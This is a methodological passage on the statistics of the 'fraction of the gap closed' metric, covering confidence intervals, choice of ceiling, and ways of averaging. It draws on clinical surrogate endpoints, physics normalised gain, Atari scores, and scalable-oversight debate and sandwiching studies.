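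### Treating the ceiling as known

Many studies take the ceiling from an earlier publication and treat it as exact, which leaves R² Var(C) out of the formula. The omission matters little when the fraction is small and most when it is near 1, which is when people are likely to conclude that novices have matched experts.

For Khan's human judges, the floor was 60%, the score after debate was 88%, and the borrowed ceiling was 89%. If each score rested on 200 independent judgements, the standard error of the fraction would be 0.08 if the ceiling were known exactly and 0.11 if it were measured (calculated here). Even the larger figure covers only random error. The borrowed ceiling may also have come from easier questions or a different kind of expert, and a larger sample of the same experts would not remove that uncertainty.

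Franz warns against the shortcut of treating the whole denominator as exact and dividing the gain and its standard error by the measured gap. In the first invented experiment, this gives a standard error of 0.24, which is too large because the shortcut ignores that an error in the floor shifts the gain and the gap in the same direction. For fractions above 1, the standard error tends to be too small. In both cases, the shortcut gives no sign that the gap might be zero.

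Dunn and colleagues' re-analysis of a tuberculosis prevention trial shows how much an unmeasured score can matter. The trial compared a one-month treatment with the standard nine-month one but had no placebo group, so the missing score was the floor rather than the ceiling. Disease rates in the two groups were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.67 cases per 100 person-years. The 90% interval for the preserved benefit ran from 0.35 to 3.63 when Dunn and colleagues assumed a rate of around 1 without treatment, and from 0.76 to 1.37 when they assumed a rate of around 2.

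The central estimate was close to 1 under both assumptions, so that number alone would not have shown the difference. Researchers with a borrowed ceiling can similarly report the interval for several plausible values. A perfect score is the exception, since its variance really is zero.

### The proportion of treatment effect explained

Medical statisticians ran into the same difficulty in the 1990s. It can take years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks, but only months to see whether it lowers cholesterol. Researchers therefore wanted to know how much of a drug's effect on heart disease its effect on cholesterol could account for. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed this measure:

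proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for cholesterol / effect without adjustment)

The fraction of the gap closed has the same form, R = 1 − (C − A)/(C − F). The shortfall that remains after help, C − A, corresponds to the adjusted effect, and the original gap, C − F, corresponds to the unadjusted effect.

Freedman and colleagues applied the measure to a trial in which 3,806 men took either the drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The drug's effect on heart disease was −0.261 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.122, and −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol. The proportion explained was therefore 0.50, but its 95% Fieller interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which they called "too wide to convey any useful information". The interval was this wide even though the denominator, the unadjusted effect, was statistically significant at 2.1 times its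 standard error.

Freedman and colleagues advised that the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its standard error. They calculated the probability that a study could show that the intermediate measure explains more than half of the effect when it actually explains all of the effect. This probability depends on the correlation between the adjusted and unadjusted effects, which was about 0.9 in the cholesterol trial. For three independent scores of equal precision, the corresponding correlation between shortfall and gap is 0.5 (calculated here). These are the probabilities they give for the two correlations.

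| Unadjusted effect, in standard errors | More than 0.50, correlation 0.9 | More than 0.50, correlation 0.5 | More than 0.75, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.60 |

Suppose help closes the whole gap, and the gap is four standard errors wide. If the scores are independent, an experiment has a 64% chance of showing that help closed more than half the gap, but only a 20% chance of showing that it closed more than three-quarters. A gap of four standard errors is therefore closer to a minimum than a guarantee of precision. Using the same questions in every condition can improve these chances by making the scores more correlated.

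Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) were more critical of the measure in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. In a trial with 190 patients who were losing their sight, the proportion explained was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would still have run from 0.22 to 0.75. Buyse and Molenberghs also objected that the measure can fall below 0 or above 1, which a true proportion cannot.

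Their strongest objection is that researchers want a substitute such as cholesterol because the effect on the disease is hard to measure, yet that effect is the fraction's denominator. If they could measure it precisely, they would hardly need the substitute. This objection does not apply to novice judges, because researchers can choose tasks on which experts are far better than novices, and collecting more judgements is easier than following patients for years.

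Buyse and Molenberghs also criticised the proportion for combining quantities that are better reported separately. In a second analysis of the same trial, the proportion explained had an interval from −0.22 to 1.51, while the association between the early and late eye tests was 0.75, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.82. Reporting only the proportion would have hidden the precise estimate of the association. Similarly, reporting only the fraction in a judge study can hide a well-measured gain when the gap is poorly measured.

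Freedman (2001), in *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*, later compared methods by simulation. Fieller's intervals contained the true value more reliably than those from the *delta method*, which uses the same kind of straight-line approximation as the variance formula above. He concluded that the proportion would probably be of limited use in clinical trials, where effects are rarely large enough, but more useful in epidemiology. Despite such criticism, *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* still uses the proportion, while noting that it is undefined when the total effect is zero.

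### Reporting the result

A study should report the raw scores first, because they remain meaningful however small the gap is. Miller recommends giving the number of questions and the standard error with each score and, when questions come in related groups, the number of groups. A judge study should also give the number of judges and the source of the ceiling.

Next comes the gap in points, with a 95% interval that allows for shared questions and repeated judges. The gain needs an interval too, since it may be the more useful result. The fraction comes last, and only if the gap supports one:

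- If the interval for the gap includes zero, the report should give no single fraction. It can still state Fieller's set, which may rule out some values.
- If the gap is between about two and four standard errors, the fraction should appear only with its Fieller interval, which will often be very wide. In the 30-problem programming study, the gap to unassisted experts was 2.2 standard errors, and the interval around the fraction of 1.25 runs from 0.46 to 9.2 (calculated here as if all results were independent).
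- If the gap is at least four standard errors, the fraction may be worth reporting as a main result, still with its interval.

The two invented experiments would look like this.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per condition | 200 | 200 |
| Floor (standard error) | 60.0% (3.5) | 60.0% (3.5) |
| Assisted score (standard error) | 70.0% (3.2) | 62.5% (3.4) |
| Ceiling (standard error) | 80.0% (2.8) | 65.0% (3.4) |
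| Gain in points (95% interval) | 10.0 (0.7 to 19.3) | 2.5 (−7.0 to 12.0) |
| Gap in points (95% interval) | 20.0 (11.2 to 28.8) | 5.0 (−4.5 to 14.5) |
| Gap in standard errors | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Fraction (95% Fieller set) | 0.50 (0.05 to 0.91) | none (every value possible) |

Even in the first experiment, the help could have closed almost none of the gap or nearly all of it. Reducing the standard error of that experiment's fraction to 0.05 would take about 3,100 independent judgements per condition (calculated here).

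Withholding fractions when the gap is small is a form of selective reporting, and it can produce the bias described above. Researchers should therefore set the minimum gap for reporting a fraction before they see the scores, and publish the raw scores and the gap for every task, including those without a fraction.

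## Comparing and averaging fractions across tasks

Averaging fractions across tasks treats equal fractions as equal gains, even when the gains in points differ. Closing half of a 50-point gap is a gain of 25 points, while closing half of a 4-point gap is a gain of only 2. In both cases the novices finished midway between floor and ceiling. The ceilings may also differ, with one set by experts and the other a perfect score.

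### Guessing and log-odds

Some tasks offer two answers and others four. Correcting the scores for guessing doesn't change a fraction if its three scores have the same chance level, but it does if the ceiling comes from a test with a different number of options. Khan's human judges chose between two answers, while the readers who supplied the borrowed ceiling of 89% chose among four. If those readers knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, they knew 85.3% and would have scored 92.7% with two options. With a ceiling of 92.7%, debate closed 0.86 of the gap instead of 0.97, and consultancy closed 0.55 instead of 0.62 (calculated here). The right adjustment is probably smaller, because Khan and colleagues kept the most tempting wrong answer and removed the two that misled fewer people.

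Other changes of scale, such as from accuracy to log-odds, do alter the fraction. The *log-odds* of a score is the logarithm of its odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. With a floor of 50%, an assisted score of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the fraction in accuracy is 25/40, or 0.625. The odds at those three scores are 1, 3 and 9. They tripled with help and would have to triple again to reach the ceiling, so the fraction in log-odds is 0.50.

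The choice between accuracy and log-odds can even reverse the order of two tasks. If novices score 10% alone and 30% with help on the second task, and experts score 50%, the fraction of the gap closed is 0.50 in accuracy and 0.61 in log-odds (calculated here). Help therefore looks more successful on the first task when measured in accuracy, but on the second when measured in log-odds.

The choice between accuracy and log-odds depends on what one cares about. Accuracy suits someone who cares about the number of mistakes, because every extra right answer counts equally. Log-odds may suit someone who thinks that going from 98% to 99% is a bigger achievement than going from 50% to 51%. But a perfect score has infinite log-odds, so it can't be used as the ceiling on that scale. Researchers should choose a scale before they see which one makes their method look better.

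### Three ways to average

The following invented results come from three tasks that matter equally.

| Task | Floor | Assisted score | Ceiling | Gain | Gap | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 90% | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80% | 83% | 84% | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 70% | 67% | 72% | −3 | 2 | −1.50 |

The mean of the fractions is −0.12, which suggests that the help did harm, but the median is 0.40. The *pooled fraction* is the total gain (20 points) divided by the total gap (56 points), or 0.36.

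The mean is the expected fraction on a task drawn at random from the three. It would be useful if every fraction were well measured, but here a three-point loss on one task outweighs a twenty-point gain on another in the mean. If the assisted score on task 3 had been 69% instead of 67%, the mean would have been 0.22. The same change would have raised the pooled fraction only from 0.36 to 0.39 and would not have changed the median.

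The median describes a typical task. It ignores how badly the help failed on task 3, which is an advantage if −1.50 is noise and a drawback if the help really is harmful there. With only three tasks, the median is the result of a single task.

The pooled fraction is the share of the total points between floor and ceiling that the help recovered. It equals an average of the tasks' fractions weighted by their gaps, so task 1 has a weight of 50/56, and the contributions of tasks 2 and 3 happen to cancel out. This weighting makes the pooled fraction much steadier than the mean, but it also means the result mostly reflects the task with the widest gap. If tasks differ in importance or frequency, researchers can multiply each gain and each gap by a weight before adding them. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used would be zero here by rule, because one fraction is negative.

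No single average reveals that the help worked on two tasks and failed on the third, so the table should accompany any of them.

### Debate on nine tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and unaided answers on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each, with two possible answers per question. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were four models of differing ability, including Gemini Pro 1.5.

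Three tasks, including QuALITY, had an information gap because the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On the other six, the judge saw everything, so any gap was in skill. Five of those six were text-only tests of mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and the sixth combined text with images.

Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies and describe the comparisons in words, which is enough to determine the sign of the fraction for most judges. The signs below were worked out for this report. The ceiling is the judge's own score with the article where there was one, and a perfect score otherwise.

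| Judge | Article hidden (3 tasks) | Nothing hidden, text only (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no improvement | negative |
| GPT-3.5 | between 0 and 1 | positive (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | between 0 and 1 | no clear difference from 0 (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | between 0 and 1 | negative |

On the image task, debate made no significant difference compared with answering directly (p = 0.11). A single average over all nine tasks would hide the main finding that debate helped most judges when they lacked the article but helped little or not at all when they lacked skill.

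In the last row, the judge is the same model as the debaters. If the debaters' solo score were the ceiling, the floor and ceiling would be equal on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and the fraction would be undefined. Kenton and colleagues therefore think this judge reveals little about scalable oversight. They also think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and they regard the middle two judges as the most informative.

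Even within one type of task, the averages combine gaps of different sizes. Judges may not need the article for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, because models already know many of the facts. For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the answer, so having it presumably made a large difference. Each task supplied the same number of questions, so dividing the average gain by the average gap would give the pooled fraction, in which GPQA would probably count for far more than BoolQ. Fractions for single tasks would avoid this but would be noisy. With 128 questions, the gap between a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80% is only 3.6 standard errors, treating the two scores as independent.

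A perfect score is also a more reasonable ceiling for some tasks than for others. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates on logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In 6 of the 12 on common misconceptions, the question itself was ambiguous. A better judge could avoid the logical errors but might still get the ambiguous questions wrong.

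In another comparison, the consultant or one of the debaters argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 71% of those with images. Judges mostly accepted the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, while in debate they rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. Judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate on the hidden-article tasks and roughly as accurate on the others.

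The stronger model's own accuracy can produce such a difference even if judges behave the same way on both tasks. In an invented example, judges in consultancy are right 95% of the time when the consultant is right and 20% when it is wrong, and the corresponding figures for debate are 85% and 45%. If the stronger model is right on 88% of questions, judges score 86% with consultancy and 80% with debate. If it is right on 71%, they score 73% with either method. The fraction of the gap a method closes on one task may therefore be a poor guide to the fraction it closes on another where the stronger model makes more mistakes.

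### Choosing a judge for each subject

Whether a pair of models has a usable gap depends on the subject. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected long answers on medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the artificial language Lojban. Experts had confirmed that each answer was right or marked what was wrong with it. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 then had to tell correct answers from flawed ones and identify the errors. These are the shares of errors that the best model and the expert baseline identified correctly.

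| Subject | Best model | Expert baseline | Expert minus model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% | −46.0 |
| Law | 81.9% | 58.7% | −23.2 |
| Arguments about programs | 76.8% | 59.6% | −17.2 |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% | 0.1 |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% | 2.7 |
| University mathematics and science theorems | 87.4% | 90.5% | 3.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 69.1% | 78.5% | 9.4 |

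On the first three subjects, an assisted judge that matched the best model would beat the experts, so the experts' score would be a poor ceiling. Researchers could instead use a perfect score on the expert-checked labels as the ceiling.

The baselines also differ in kind. Medical exam questions use a single clinician, and surgery uses a majority vote of three. The theorems and graduate-level science use OpenAI's model o3, which was given both a correct and a flawed solution. Closing half of the gap to a single clinician is hardly the same achievement as closing half of the gap to a model that has the solution, even if both fractions are 0.50.

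The main score for telling correct answers from flawed ones is F1 for the correct answers, which depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that called everything correct would score 0.44 on the medical exam answers and 0.81 on the sentences about surgery (calculated here from the numbers of correct and flawed items). The clinician's 0.55 on the exam answers is therefore only a little better than approving everything, while the same score on the surgery sentences would be much worse.

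Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recommend the error-finding tests for Lojban, programming arguments and medical exam questions, among others, for sandwiching experiments with a model as the judge, because the models' scores on these tests are far enough apart. Llama 3.3 70B was often the weakest model and could serve as the judge.

The best choice of judge can change with the subject and even with the test. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct graduate-level science answers from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the errors. With GPT-4o as the judge and Claude Opus 4 as the ceiling, there is hardly any gap on the first test but a usable one on the second. In law, GPT-4o and o3-mini were very poor at finding errors while the Claude models were strong, yet o3-mini matched the human experts on arguments about programs. Researchers who use the same pair of models for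 all subjects will get a mixture of wide, narrow and negative gaps. It would be better to choose a pair for each subject, using questions that are not in the experiment.

### Normalised gain in physics teaching

Physics teachers have used the same formula for decades and have argued about whether it allows fair comparisons. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, surveyed 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students who took a mechanics test at the beginning and the end. For each course he calculated the *normalised gain*:

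normalised gain = (average after − average before) / (100% − average before)

This is the fraction of the gap closed, with the first test as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. It averaged 0.23 in 14 traditional courses and 0.48 in 48 courses that had students discuss problems and do activities with immediate feedback. Hake thought the measure allowed comparisons between very different classes because its correlation with the starting score was only 0.02. The correlation with the starting score was −0.49 for the gain in points and 0.55 for the final score.

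Critics have accused normalised gain of favouring classes with low starting scores and of favouring those with high ones, and either can happen. If two classes both finish at 80%, the one that started at 40% has a normalised gain of 0.67 and the one that started at 60% has 0.50. If both classes instead gain 20 points, the figures are 0.33 and 0.50. The economist William Becker, quoted in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, made the first criticism, that normalised gain falls as the starting score rises. The paper's reply is that the difference between Hake's two types of course was large compared with the spread within each type.

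Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, found the opposite pattern in data from 4,551 students in 89 courses. Classes with higher starting scores tended to have higher normalised gains (correlation 0.43). The correlation almost disappeared with Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores instead of by the room for improvement. They also compared men and women in 43 courses, and men started ahead in 41 of them. Men improved more than women in 33 of the 43 courses according to normalised gain, but in only 22 according to Cohen's d.

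Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain favours groups that start with higher scores. Their data clearly show that normalised gain and Cohen's d disagree, but it is less clear which is misleading. Better-prepared students may really learn a larger share of what they have left to learn, and Cohen's d depends on how much scores vary within the class. Anyone comparing how much a chatbot helps law students and laypeople to judge legal answers would have to choose between the same measures, and should at least report each group's starting score and its gain in points.

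The calculation is much less stable for individual students. On a 30-question test, a student who goes from 29 right answers to 26 has a normalised gain of −3, while the maximum is 1. Nissen and colleagues put the lowest possible value at about −32. Hake avoided this problem by calculating one fraction from the class averages, which is again the pooled fraction. Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, points out that the average of the students' own fractions is generally different. After Nissen and colleagues removed implausible results, the two measures correlated at 0.93, and where they differed noticeably, the average of individual fractions was lower.

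Marx and Cummings proposed dividing a loss by the largest possible loss instead of the largest possible gain. Task 3 in the invented example would then score −3/70, or −0.04, instead of −1.50, and the mean of the three tasks would be 0.37 (calculated here). But the fraction for a loss then depends on where the scale's zero is set. If guessing scores 50% and the researchers correct for it, the same loss becomes −3/20, or −0.15.

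Researchers disagree about whether normalised gains have a meaningful average. According to Coletta (2023), Burkholder and colleagues argued that the gains of classes approximately follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or standard deviation. Coletta disputes this in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*. Franz's warning about ratios with an uncertain denominator raises the same concern for judge studies, where adding tasks with tiny gaps may not make the mean fraction more reliable.

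The measure still has defenders, including Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, and Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*. Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond Normalized Gain*, propose supplementing it with results that show how students with different levels of preparation fared. A judge study with enough participants could similarly report the floor and the gain separately for novices who know more about the subject and those who know less.

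### Human-normalised Atari scores

In research on game-playing AI, a few small gaps dominated a well-known average. Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who introduced the system DQN in *Nature* in 2015, tested it on 49 Atari games and compared it with random play and a professional games tester:

human-normalised score = (system − random play) / (human − random play)

In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684. The tester was barely better than random play, so DQN's normalised score was 25.4. DQN's normalised scores were also high in Boxing (17.1) and Breakout (13.3), where the gap between the tester and random play was also small. Over all 49 games, the mean was about 2.4 and the median about 0.93. These three games supplied nearly half of the mean, which would be about 1.35 without them (calculated here). Someone who saw only the mean might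 conclude that DQN was more than twice as good as a person, although it was worse than the tester on about half of the games.

The choice of human also affected the results. The tester scored 4.3 in Boxing, but later papers used a human score of 12.1, which lowers DQN's result from 17.1 to 6.0. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde proposed in 2019 comparing systems with human world records instead. Against the Breakout record of 864 points, DQN's result falls from 13.3 to 0.46 (both calculated here). Pooling would not have worked either, because a point in Video Pinball isn't comparable to a point in Boxing. Judge studies have less of this problem because they can usually score every task by the share of right answers.

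### When a ranking is sound

Ranking methods by the fraction of the gap closed is sound when researchers test them on the same task with the same floor and ceiling, and the ceiling is above the floor. This gives the same order as ranking them by assisted score, as with debate and consultancy in Khan's human experiment.

Ranking results by PGR can give the wrong order if their floors or ceilings differ. With consultancy, Khan's more capable AI judges had a lower PGR than the weaker ones even though they were no less accurate. Using different questions can also give the wrong order, unless both sets are large random samples from the same source.

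Two methods can swap ranks when researchers switch from one average to another, even if both methods have the same floor and ceiling on every task. In this invented example, the gap is 50 points on one task and 4 on the other.

| Method | Gain on the wide gap | Gain on the narrow gap | Mean fraction | Pooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 points | 0 points | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Y | 10 points | 2 points | 0.35 | 0.22 |

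Method Y has the higher mean fraction, but method X has the higher pooled fraction. Which method is better depends on how much each task matters, and researchers should decide that before they see the results.

If one method does better on every task, it comes out ahead by the mean, the median and the pooled fraction, so there is no need to choose among them. Kenton and colleagues report that debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer, though the evidence from the image task is weaker. Whether debate did better than unaided judges depended on the type of task. If more of the nine tasks had used hidden articles, debate would probably have had a higher average, and if none had, its average might have been close to zero.
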